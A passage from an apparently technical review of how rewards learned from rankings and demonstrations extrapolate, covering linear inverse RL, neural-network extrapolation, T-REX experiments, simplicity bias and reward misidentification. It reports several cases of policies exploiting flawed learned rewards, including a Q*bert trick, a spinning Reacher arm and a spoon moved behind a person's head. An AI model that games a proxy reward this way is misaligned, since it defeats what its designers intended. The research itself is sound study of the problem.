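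In simulation, this robot avoided the lava. It also did so when its features were 50 raw sensor readings with no lava indicator, though all methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrain types. A variant of the experiment resembles the case of the rover's headlights. Two sensors agreed about the terrain on every training map, so the data did not determine how to divide the weight between them, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

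Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution is indiscriminate. In the calculation above, the robot would still go round the two cells if they held gold instead of lava. The method also relies on a linear reward that is close to the true one. If the features were the red, green and blue values of the terrain, probably no weights would give the right reward.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, reach a similar conclusion for comparisons. They assume a linear reward and Bradley–Terry choices, and bound the error in the learned weights after n comparisons of d features:

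‖ŵ − w‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and C is a constant. The subscript Σ means that the bound scales the error in each direction by how much the compared options differed in that direction. Error in a direction where they never differed is ignored, so the bound can shrink to zero while the weight in that direction stays completely wrong. Zhu and his co-authors construct a four-action problem in which a policy that maximises the best-fitting reward stays at least 0.1 short of the optimum on average, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic policy, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly, approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n.

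Both kinds of caution need a reference point. Shifting all features by a constant never changes which of two actions has the higher reward under given weights, but it can change which has the better worst case, meaning the lowest reward under any candidate weights. If the designer shifts the features so that one action's are all zero, that action's worst case is 0, and the robot will choose it unless the other action is better under every candidate weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by placing the zero at the average feature counts from training. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. With either choice, a cautious linear learner will stay close to what it has already seen when it is uncertain.

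### What knowing the signs buys

Extra knowledge about the reward can justify a bolder extrapolation. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, keep the linear reward of Abbeel and Ng but assume that the designer knows the sign of every weight. The designer can then reverse the sign of any feature with a negative weight, so that increasing a feature never lowers the reward. The true weights are still unknown, but they are now non-negative and are scaled to sum to 1.

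They treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights that make this policy look worst relative to the expert, and the learner wants the best result it can secure:

g = max over policies, min over weights of [ w · Φ(policy) − w · Φ(expert) ]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy's lead over the expert is smallest. So g is positive exactly when some policy, possibly a random mixture, beats the expert on every feature at once. It is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. Given enough demonstrations and computation, the learned policy satisfies, with high probability,

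V(policy) ≥ V(expert) + g − ε

where V is the expected return under the true reward and ε is a chosen tolerance. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee held the learner close to the expert from both sides. This one has no upper limit.

Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and went off the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced this behaviour. Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It produced a policy with the same results when given no expert, so the improvement seems to have come entirely from the signs of the feature weights, not from the bad driver's demonstrations. With a fast expert who was indifferent to collisions, it kept the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 a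 second.

A designer who does not know the sign of a feature can list both the feature and its negative. No policy can beat the expert on both, so g falls to zero and the learner goes back to copying the expert. A ranking can provide some information about the sign. If speed is the only feature, the ranking of the rover's three runs shows that its weight is positive, but if brightness is also a feature, either weight could be negative.

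Knowing the signs also requires knowing that speed is good at 8 m/s as well as at 3, which the ranking leaves open. If B is the true reward, the designer can make it linear by listing v and −v², both with positive weights. Suppose the expert drives steadily at 3 m/s. To beat the expert on both features, a policy needs an average speed above 3 and an average squared speed below 9. No policy can do this, because the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. So g is zero, and adding −v² lets the list express the right reward but removes the guarantee of improvement.

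*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) notes that this line of work usually still assumes that the true cost is a weighted average of basis costs chosen in advance. In the paper's inventory problem, where that assumption was true, the restriction made the weights converge faster but was too rigid in larger versions of the problem.

### When linear extrapolation is exact

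Under two conditions, a linear reward extrapolates perfectly. The true reward must be a weighted sum of the listed features, and the comparisons must vary every combination of features that matters. Suppose B is the true reward, the features are v and v², and the operator's answers reveal the sizes of the gaps as well as their order. The step from 1 to 2 m/s is worth 0.625 and the step from 2 to 3 is worth 0.375, so

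w₁ + 3w₂ = 0.625 and w₁ + 5w₂ = 0.375

The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1/8. With these weights, the predicted reward for driving peaks at 4 m/s and falls to zero at 8 m/s, although none of the three runs was faster than 3 m/s.

With v and a constant as the only features, the first condition fails, and the failure doesn't show in the fit. The best straight-line fit to B's values at 1, 2 and 3 m/s is within 0.09 of each, but at 8 m/s it predicts 4.4 when the true value is 0.

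Recent theory of preference learning, mostly for language models, still assumes both conditions. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, state them explicitly and call such assumptions standard. Their version of the second condition is that no combination of features has the same value for both members of every pair the reference policy generates. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe linear rewards as a tractable baseline and say that a richer reward would add an approximation error to their bound. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses a linear reward on top of a fixed encoder.

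The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be the internal activations of a large network. Designers often freeze a pretrained model and train only a final linear layer on the preferences, and Bayesian REX also puts a linear reward on learned features. Using learned features makes it more plausible that some weighted sum fits the true reward, but it makes the second condition harder to check, because nobody chose the features or knows what each one measures. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, doubt that this condition holds in practice. They observe that limited variety in the prompts usually confines the feature vectors to a small part of the space, which makes recovering the true weights "mathematically impossible", even though their learner sees the actual rewards rather than just preferences.

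Cho and Sun also assume that no policy they consider gives any response more than a fixed multiple of the probability the original model gives it. Their theory therefore does not cover responses that the original model never gives. They consider this assumption reasonable for language models, where preference training refines a model that is already competent. It would not suit the rover, whose operator wants speeds that no demonstration reached.

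Whether the rover extrapolates correctly depends on the first condition, which the demonstrations cannot test above 3 m/s. If the true reward equals v up to 3 m/s and drops to zero above that, both gaps are still exactly 1. The same calculation then gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which fits every comparison perfectly but sends the rover to 8 m/s, where the true reward is zero.

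## How does a neural-network reward continue beyond its data?

The designer's feature list determines which shapes a linear reward's extrapolation can take. A neural network forms its own features during training and can fit almost any curve over the range of the demonstrations, but it is much less flexible beyond that range. Some networks continue in a straight line, and others approach a constant. For the rover, the straight line resembles reward A, which keeps rising with speed, and the constant roughly resembles reward C, which stops rising at 3 m/s.

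### Straight lines after the last bend

The reward networks in T-REX's robot experiments consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Plotted against a single input, a unit's output is flat on one side of a bend and a straight slope on the other, so a network of these units produces straight pieces joined at bends. Training puts the bends where they reduce the loss, mostly among the training data. Beyond the outermost bend, the last piece continues in a straight line indefinitely.

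Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to x² between −3 and 3, and the fit was almost exact in that range. Beyond 3, a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, because the slope of x² at 3 is 6. At x = 6 this line gives 27, while the true value is 36.

Every ReLU network must become straight eventually, because it has a finite number of pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside it, the lines explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved a version of this. Take a direction v from the origin and move a distance t along it. As t grows, the change in the network's output over a further distance h approaches a fixed slope times h:

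f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h

The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss, in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same behaviour.

If the rover's network reproduces reward B at the three demonstrated speeds, and its last linear piece passes through the values at 2 and 3 m/s, that piece has a slope of 0.375. The network therefore predicts a reward of 3.75 at 8 m/s, where B is zero. A rover maximizing this reward would drive at its top speed, as it would under A, even though the network matches B on all the data.

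A linear reward applies the same weights everywhere, whereas a network's slope β_v can be different in every direction. In each of the rover's three runs, speed equals brightness, so the runs lie along a single direction, and the ranking constrains the slope very little in the direction where speed rises and the headlights stay off.

Xu and colleagues also worked out when the straight line is correct. The true function must be linear, and the training data must include points in every direction from the origin. With enough such data, the network converges to the true function everywhere. This requirement is stricter than that for a linear model, which needs only enough independent examples to solve for its weights. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the errors became much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs had only one sign. The rover's speed and brightness are never negative,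 so its raw data could not cover every direction even if the operator ranked hundreds of runs.

The position of the origin also matters when the training data all lie very far from it and the prediction is made near it. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that the extrapolation is then quadratic.

Other types of unit produce other shapes. A sigmoid unit flattens on both sides, so a network of sigmoid units reaches a plateau on each side. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment, the two plateaus were near 20 and 23, although the curve had reached only 9 at the edge of the data. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, and a single GELU unit flattens on one side. But a network usually contains units facing both ways, and 14 of the 15 GELU networks they trained for a further check grew without limit on both sides.

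### Why other networks drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with image or text inputs. Across eight datasets, as the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions converged towards a single value, the *optimal constant solution*. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared loss, it is the average of the training labels.

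Training inputs produce internal signals that vary mainly in a few directions, and the trained weights respond mainly to those directions. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that lies partly outside them, so the signal weakens as it passes through each layer. The biases, constants added at each layer, do not weaken, so they come to dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the optimal constant. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network, and say they cannot yet predict when the effect will occur.

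In one of their experiments, a model learned to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes or for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. The average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a model that falls back on averages will abstain. As the images got noisier, the model did abstain more often. This caution came from how the rewards were set up. A standard classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

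Suppose a program is trained with squared loss on rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the rover's three speeds. The optimal constant is 2, so the predicted reward would fall from 3 towards 2 as the rover went faster, and the best speed would be near the frontier. Reward C is a special case in which the constant equals the reward at the frontier, so going faster would not change the reward. If the constant were above 3, unfamiliar speeds would have higher predicted rewards than any demonstrated speed.

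The straight line and the constant occur in different kinds of network. According to Rocha and colleagues, the output grows without limit when a network has few inputs, an unrestricted numerical output and no normalisation. The output approaches a constant when the network has many inputs, when normalisation layers limit its internal signals, or when it outputs a set of probabilities.

Adding a single layer-normalisation layer can be enough to make a network's output level off away from the data instead of continuing a trend. Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer to a standard average and spread, so making a large input ten times larger hardly changes what later layers receive. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that an infinitely wide network with one such layer has a bounded expected output, however far the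 input is from the data, and that without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. They then trained small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, and with it they soon levelled off. The layer's position in the network made little difference.

The bound depends on training as well as on architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient descent from an ordinary starting point does not reach those weights. Since the data do not rule them out, this is an inductive bias of training.

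*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar collapse for tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that predict missing entries in a table. Under its assumptions, the model makes the same prediction for every query far enough from the data. None of this work claims that the constant is correct. A constant prediction reflects no more information about the new input than a linear extrapolation does, though its errors may be harder to notice because the predicted values look moderate.

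### What changes when the network learns from comparisons

These results all concern networks that learn from labels or numerical targets, but T-REX learns only from comparisons. A ReLU network's architecture gives it straight pieces under any loss, but Xu and colleagues assumed squared loss when they proved how quickly the slope settles.

Kang and colleagues tested three losses, none of which compares the outputs for two inputs. T-REX's loss does, and it stays the same when a constant is added to every reward. A network that gave every input the same reward would therefore have the same loss whatever that reward was, so there is no single optimal constant for the network to approach. Signals from unfamiliar inputs could still fade, because the fading depends more on the weights and the inputs than on the type of label. A reward learned from comparisons may therefore flatten out on unfamiliar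 images, but this is only a reasonable inference, and it leaves open whether the flat part lies above or below the best demonstrated states.

T-REX's two sets of experiments probably fall on different sides of this divide. Its robot networks take a short list of numbers describing the body and its motion, and have three plain layers of 256 ReLU units, the setting in which straight-line extrapolation is expected. Its Atari networks take four stacked video frames. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an input can't move far along a line, and an unfamiliar screen is a new arrangement of familiar values. These inputs are closer to the images that Kang and colleagues studied.

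The experiments cannot confirm this, because Brown and colleagues plotted the predicted returns of whole runs, not the reward along a path leading away from the data. A run can also beat the best demonstration without visiting any state that scores higher than the demonstrated ones. In a game that lasts as long as the player survives, a player who survives twice as long can collect twice the return from familiar screens. The experiments therefore test the method as a whole, including the policy search.

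### The robot that crawled faster

The robot experiments used the physics simulator MuJoCo and three simulated bodies: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane; Hopper, which has one leg; and Ant, which has four. The goal for each was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained a PPO learner on the true reward, saved its policy after every five training steps, and recorded one run of 1,000 time steps from each saved policy. They then kept only the worst runs, grouped into overlapping sets called stages, so that the reward network was not trained on the better ones.

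The table gives the distance travelled. The T-REX figures are averages over 25 trials, five from each of five PPO runs. The last column shows the best result PPO achieved with the true reward.

| Robot, stage | Runs used | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by date | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 | 199.11 |
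| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 | 182.23 |

The policy maximised the average output of five reward networks, plus a fixed penalty for large joint forces. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned reward must account for their progress.

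On HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX beat the best demonstration at every stage. Stage 1 on HalfCheetah used only the nine worst runs, and the T-REX policy travelled almost four times as far as the best of them, but less than a quarter as far as PPO trained with the true reward. A HalfCheetah learner crawls before it tries to walk upright, so the stage 1 runs show crawling, and the T-REX policy learned a faster crawl. At stage 2 its gait resembled that of the best demonstration but was somewhat steadier. It learned a gait that Brown and colleagues call near-optimal only at stage 3.

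Among crawling runs, the better ones crawl faster, so a reward for fast crawling explains the ranking as well as a reward for speed in general. No comparison indicated that standing up had any value. The crawl that T-REX produced continues the improvement in these runs but keeps their style of movement.

A learned reward can rank other policies' runs correctly and still produce a limited policy when used for training. On HalfCheetah runs far better than any demonstration, the stage 1 reward's predicted returns correlated strongly with the true ones. It therefore gave good gaits high scores, yet the policy trained on it still crawled. Perhaps an even faster crawl, absent from the test runs, scored higher than running did. Or PPO may have converged on crawling before it found a better gait. PPO can find a fast gait with the true reward, but doing so may be harder with the learned one.

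T-REX failed on Ant. Stage 2 had 40 demonstrations, the most of any experiment, and the best travelled 54.64, but the T-REX policy travelled only 7.34. A method that copied the best demonstration reached 26.56. Predicted returns for Ant also correlated less well with true returns. Better demonstrations did not reliably help on Hopper either, where stage 2 produced a worse policy than stage 1.

Ranking the runs by date rather than true score made little difference. The policies learned from the date ranking beat the best demonstration on every stage except Ant's second, where the true ranking also failed. On HalfCheetah they did slightly better than those learned from the true ranking at stages 1 and 3, though the stage 3 results varied widely between trials. A learner does not improve with every update, so a ranking by date contains some errors. In a separate test on the first Hopper stage,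 Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring runs at random, and T-REX performed well until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order.

### Seven games out of eight

For the eight Atari games, the twelve ranked runs again came from a PPO learner. Brown and colleagues covered up the on-screen score and number of lives, because the network could otherwise learn to use only the score. They then trained a PPO agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames. The table also includes results from the Mechanical Turk workers' comparisons.

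| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' comparisons | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
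| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

Every T-REX figure is the average of 30 games played by the best of three training runs. Choosing the best run overstates what a user would get from a single run, and a user without the true score would not know which of the three to keep.

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Space Invaders, for example, the network extrapolated correctly. Among the screens that Brown and colleagues examined, the one with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration. The one with the lowest showed the start of the game, with all the aliens alive. The demonstrations had presumably shown that fewer aliens were better, and the network continued this trend to zero.

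In Pong, the trend reversed beyond the frontier. The T-REX reward favoured longer games that ended without a clear win or loss, which Brown and colleagues describe as overfitting to the demonstrations. Pong's scoring rules could explain this. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so a player who loses 21–0 plays 21 points, and one who loses 21–15, as in the best demonstration, plays 36. Games get longer as a losing player improves, but once the player starts winning, further improvement shortens them again, down to 21 points for a perfect game. The ranked games were all losses, so the longer games were also the better ones. A policy that averages a score of −2 plays about 40 points per game, which is almost the maximum.

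The policy for Hero scored zero, although one demonstration had scored 13,235. Hero is a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies. Brown and colleagues attribute the policy's failure to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. They found the screen with the highest predicted reward hard to interpret, so it doesn't show what the network had learned.

The most impressive result was on Q*bert, where the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. Yet the learned reward was one of the least convincing, because its predicted returns correlated poorly with the true ones. The policy had found a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy called Coily jump off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. The learned reward led PPO to this trick even though it didn't predict the score well in general. When the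 reward was learned from the workers' less accurate comparisons, the policy's score doubled, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of how well the reward extrapolates.

With the workers' comparisons, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games. The accuracy of the comparisons does not explain which five. T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider, where 63 per cent of the pairs were in the right order, but failed on Pong, where almost 80 per cent were. Enduro had the lowest accuracy, and its policy scored almost nothing.

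Brown and colleagues also replaced the PPO demonstrations with games played by human novices, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in three of five games: Q*bert (6,869 against the novice's 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower than the best novice in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Both, like Hero, require the player to navigate a maze and balance several goals.

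More comparisons might have helped with these failures if they had covered better play. An earlier method used 3,400 further comparisons collected while its policy was training, so they covered behaviour as it improved. In the figures that Brown and colleagues quote, it scored 35,000 in Hero and 19 in Pong. It also started from much better demonstrations, which may explain part of these scores. T-REX did better in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest.

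### What later experiments found

T-REX, from 2019, trained small networks from scratch on about a dozen runs per task, so its scores are a poor guide to what a large pretrained network would learn from the same ranking. Later researchers have mostly used T-REX as a component of their own methods or as a baseline, and their results are less consistent than the original ones.

On robot arms, too, a good reward did not always produce a good policy. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (2022) trained T-REX on runs ranked automatically by a similarity score. The predicted returns tracked the true ones in four of five tasks, but the resulting policies beat behavioural cloning in only two. *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation* (2023) compared T-REX with D-REX and a new method, and found that all three predicted the returns of unseen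 runs better for HalfCheetah than for Hopper.

*TROFI*, the offline version, reports some of the best results. Over twelve robot datasets and one 3D game, its policies had a total normalised score of 1,052, compared with 1,026 for policies trained with the true reward. A constant reward gave 468 and random rewards gave 318, so the learned reward mattered. The 1,052 is slightly inflated because it uses the best of four amounts of ranked data for each robot dataset. When every run was ranked, the total for the twelve robot datasets was 960, compared with 992 for the true reward. More importantly, an offline learner has only recorded behaviour to learn from, and this one was also penalised for departing from the recorded actions. The reward therefore had to be right mainly where there was data, which is a much easier test than the one the crawling HalfCheetah faced.

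Even informative data may not prevent a bad extrapolation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies imperfect demonstrators whose maximum shortfall from the optimum is known. Each of these bounds rules out some rewards, and the method keeps those that satisfy all the bounds. The paper constructs finite datasets for which every remaining reward rates the truly optimal policy as arbitrarily close to optimal. On the same datasets, any reward fitted by the Bradley–Terry likelihood, as in T-REX, rates the optimal policy below some other policy by at least a fixed amount. These datasets are worst cases, and the comparison is not quite fair to T-REX, because a ranking does not include how far each demonstrator fell short. Still, the result means that T-REX's failures need not be due to small networks or unlucky seeds.

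The most direct check is a rerun by Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*. They trained T-REX on 100 demonstrations per task from a suboptimal PPO policy and averaged over three seeds instead of choosing the best. They also tried replacing the network with a linear function of a few hand-picked features, such as the inverse of forward speed.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX, network | T-REX, linear |
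|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76 | 194 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 112 | 284 | −171 | 195 |
| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,335 | 2,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,017 | 1,535 |
| Walker | 968 | 4,293 | 20 | 90 |

The network version beat the best demonstration only on cartpole. On Hopper and HalfCheetah it beat the average demonstration but not the best, and on the lunar lander and the walker it fell far below the average. Shah and colleagues did little tuning and were testing T-REX as a rival to their own method, so T-REX's results might improve with more tuning. But the linear version was tested under the same conditions and did at least as well on every task, which suggests that learning its own features put the network at a disadvantage here.

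In cartpole, the T-REX policy kept the pole up almost perfectly, but it moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrations did. The true reward in this task counts only how long the pole stays up, so the extra movement did not lower the policy's score. A demonstrator who cared about the movement might have rejected the policy.

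## Which features does a network credit when several explain the ranking?

The rover's three runs fit a reward for speed and a reward for brightness equally well. With a linear reward, the designer can at least see both features on the list. When several features would explain the ranking, a neural network tends to rely on whichever is easiest to learn, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. This bias affects which feature the reward depends on, while the type of network affects how the reward continues far from the data.

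### Why training finds simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that randomly chosen weights produce simple functions, meaning ones with a short description, much more often than complicated ones. Simple functions therefore take up more of the space of weights that training searches, so training that stops once it fits the data will probably stop at one of them. The underlying theory describes the form that such a bias takes if it exists. It does not prove that a particular network has this bias, though other maps with the same properties do.

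Training adds its own bias toward simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to measure this bias. They defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

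Both kinds of feature predicted the class perfectly, and the networks had enough data to learn either. Shah and colleagues tested which one a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link with the class, and measuring the accuracy again. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the banded features, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. When they joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of cars or trucks, four standard image networks also used only the simpler feature, the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 per cent accuracy.

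They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and d inputs, consisting of one simple feature, one feature in three bands, and noise. After training, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded feature, which have hardly moved from their starting values. This is probably because one class occupies the middle band and the other class the two outer ones, so the banded feature has the same average in both classes and its weights get almost no gradient early in training.

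Networks can prefer a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature could classify only 95 per cent of the examples, while each of the banded features could classify all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100 per cent.

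Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that these datasets are artificial because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers had to build examples in which the features were obvious. Their paper, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defines features for networks with one hidden layer and establishes the bias there. None of this work used rankings, but a reward model trained on comparisons is also a classifier, since it predicts which of two runs is better, so it is reasonable to expect the same bias.

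### Simple for which network?

Whether speed or brightness is simpler depends on what the network receives. If its inputs are a speedometer reading and a headlight setting, each is a single number and neither has an obvious advantage. If the input is one frame from a camera that follows the rover, the network can get the brightness by averaging a few pixels, but it can't get the speed. Several stacked frames contain the speed, but the network has to compare positions across them to get it. The brightness still needs only an average. If the network receives both a wheel sensor reading and a camera image, speed is easier to get than brightness.

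The credit a feature gets depends even on its units. Suppose the reward is linear in speed and brightness, and plain gradient descent starts from zero weights. Each step changes a weight in proportion to how much that feature differed between the compared runs. If both features go from 1 to 3 across the runs, the two weights stay equal, and a unit of brightness earns as much reward as a unit of speed. Now suppose the same brightness levels are recorded as 100, 200 and 300. The weight on brightness grows 100 times as fast, and each old unit equals 100 new ones, so an old unit of brightness earns 10,000 times as much reward as a unit of speed. A rover that had to share its battery between the motor and the headlights would then stay parked and use the power for its headlights, although the runs and their ranking haven't changed.

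A network's architecture also affects which features it credits. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites evidence that convolutional networks, a common design for images, depend heavily on an image's surface statistics. It adds that simplicity bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut, if one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

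### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues tested rewards learned from comparisons on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

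For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, replaced some of its actions with random ones to get worse runs, and recorded 324 runs in all. They then used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of runs. The reward network had two hidden layers, and its inputs contained all the information needed to compute the true reward. Because the set included runs by the undisturbed expert, the learned reward only had to lead a new policy back to behaviour like the expert's, without extrapolating to anything better.

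| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | Learned return of the policy trained on it | Learned return of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*, meaning that the learned reward predicts new comparisons well but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. The last two columns show that, in every task, the learned reward gives the bad policy a higher return than the good one, although the true reward ranks them the other way. A better reinforcement learning search would therefore not have fixed the behaviour.

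The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins as fast as it can. In the training runs, high angular velocity correlated very slightly with high reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected predictions for those runs, where the arm turned at moderate speeds. But the policy could spin the arm far faster, and the small weight multiplied by a huge velocity outweighed everything else. Among the recorded runs, the same learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target.

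The Feeding robot moves its spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Almost all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward the signed distance, as in the example of the rover's charging post. By Shah and colleagues' measure, this is the simpler explanation, because a reward based on absolute distance needs a bend at the mouth. The Itch Scratching network made the same mistake with one of its distances. It also rewarded the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

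High accuracy on new pairs did not reveal these problems, because those pairs came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training data. More data did not reliably help. On Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the accuracy from 0.939 to 0.966 and the success rate from 4 to 10 per cent, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On Feeding, the success rate rose from 6 to 60 per cent.

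### What makes misidentification more likely

Some of the network's inputs, called *distractors*, had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, these included the joint angles and angular velocities. Removing all the distractors improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. In Feeding, removing them did not help, because the main error was in how the learned reward varied with the distance from spoon to mouth, which does affect the true reward.

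Tien and colleagues also simulated judges who make mistakes. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, one gave less weight to earlier rewards, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one chose wrongly 10 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry judge's mistakes changed fewer than 3 per cent of the labels but made the policies much worse, even though the learned reward was at least as accurate on new pairs as one trained on labels without mistakes. Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse policies than others with 0.985. Adding more comparisons from that judge seemed to make the policies even worse.

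Enlarging the network did not reliably help. Results improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. On Reacher, they improved at first and then fell below those of the smallest network. To see why, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards over a chosen set of states. A large network's reward was closer to the true reward than a small network's on the states from the training runs (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the policy visited while learning (0.707 against 0.598). Label noise had the same two effects in Feeding.

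When the network could not see the food, it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spill the contents on the way, and the success rate was 4 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the task did not require seeing the food. With a full view, the learned reward gave a 97 per cent success rate in this experiment, far above the 60 per cent in the table, which shows how much these figures can vary with the set-up.

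Itch Scratching was the hardest task to repair. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, at some distance from the previous point of contact, and without pressing too hard. The network received the positions and forces needed to check these conditions, but it did not learn them even with more data, a larger network, or the distractors removed. When Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched, performance rose sharply. Without that input, the network gave each of the others a roughly constant weight throughout a run, although the value of a movement in a real scratch depends on the context. It relied on a few inputs that correlated with success instead of the combination that defined it.

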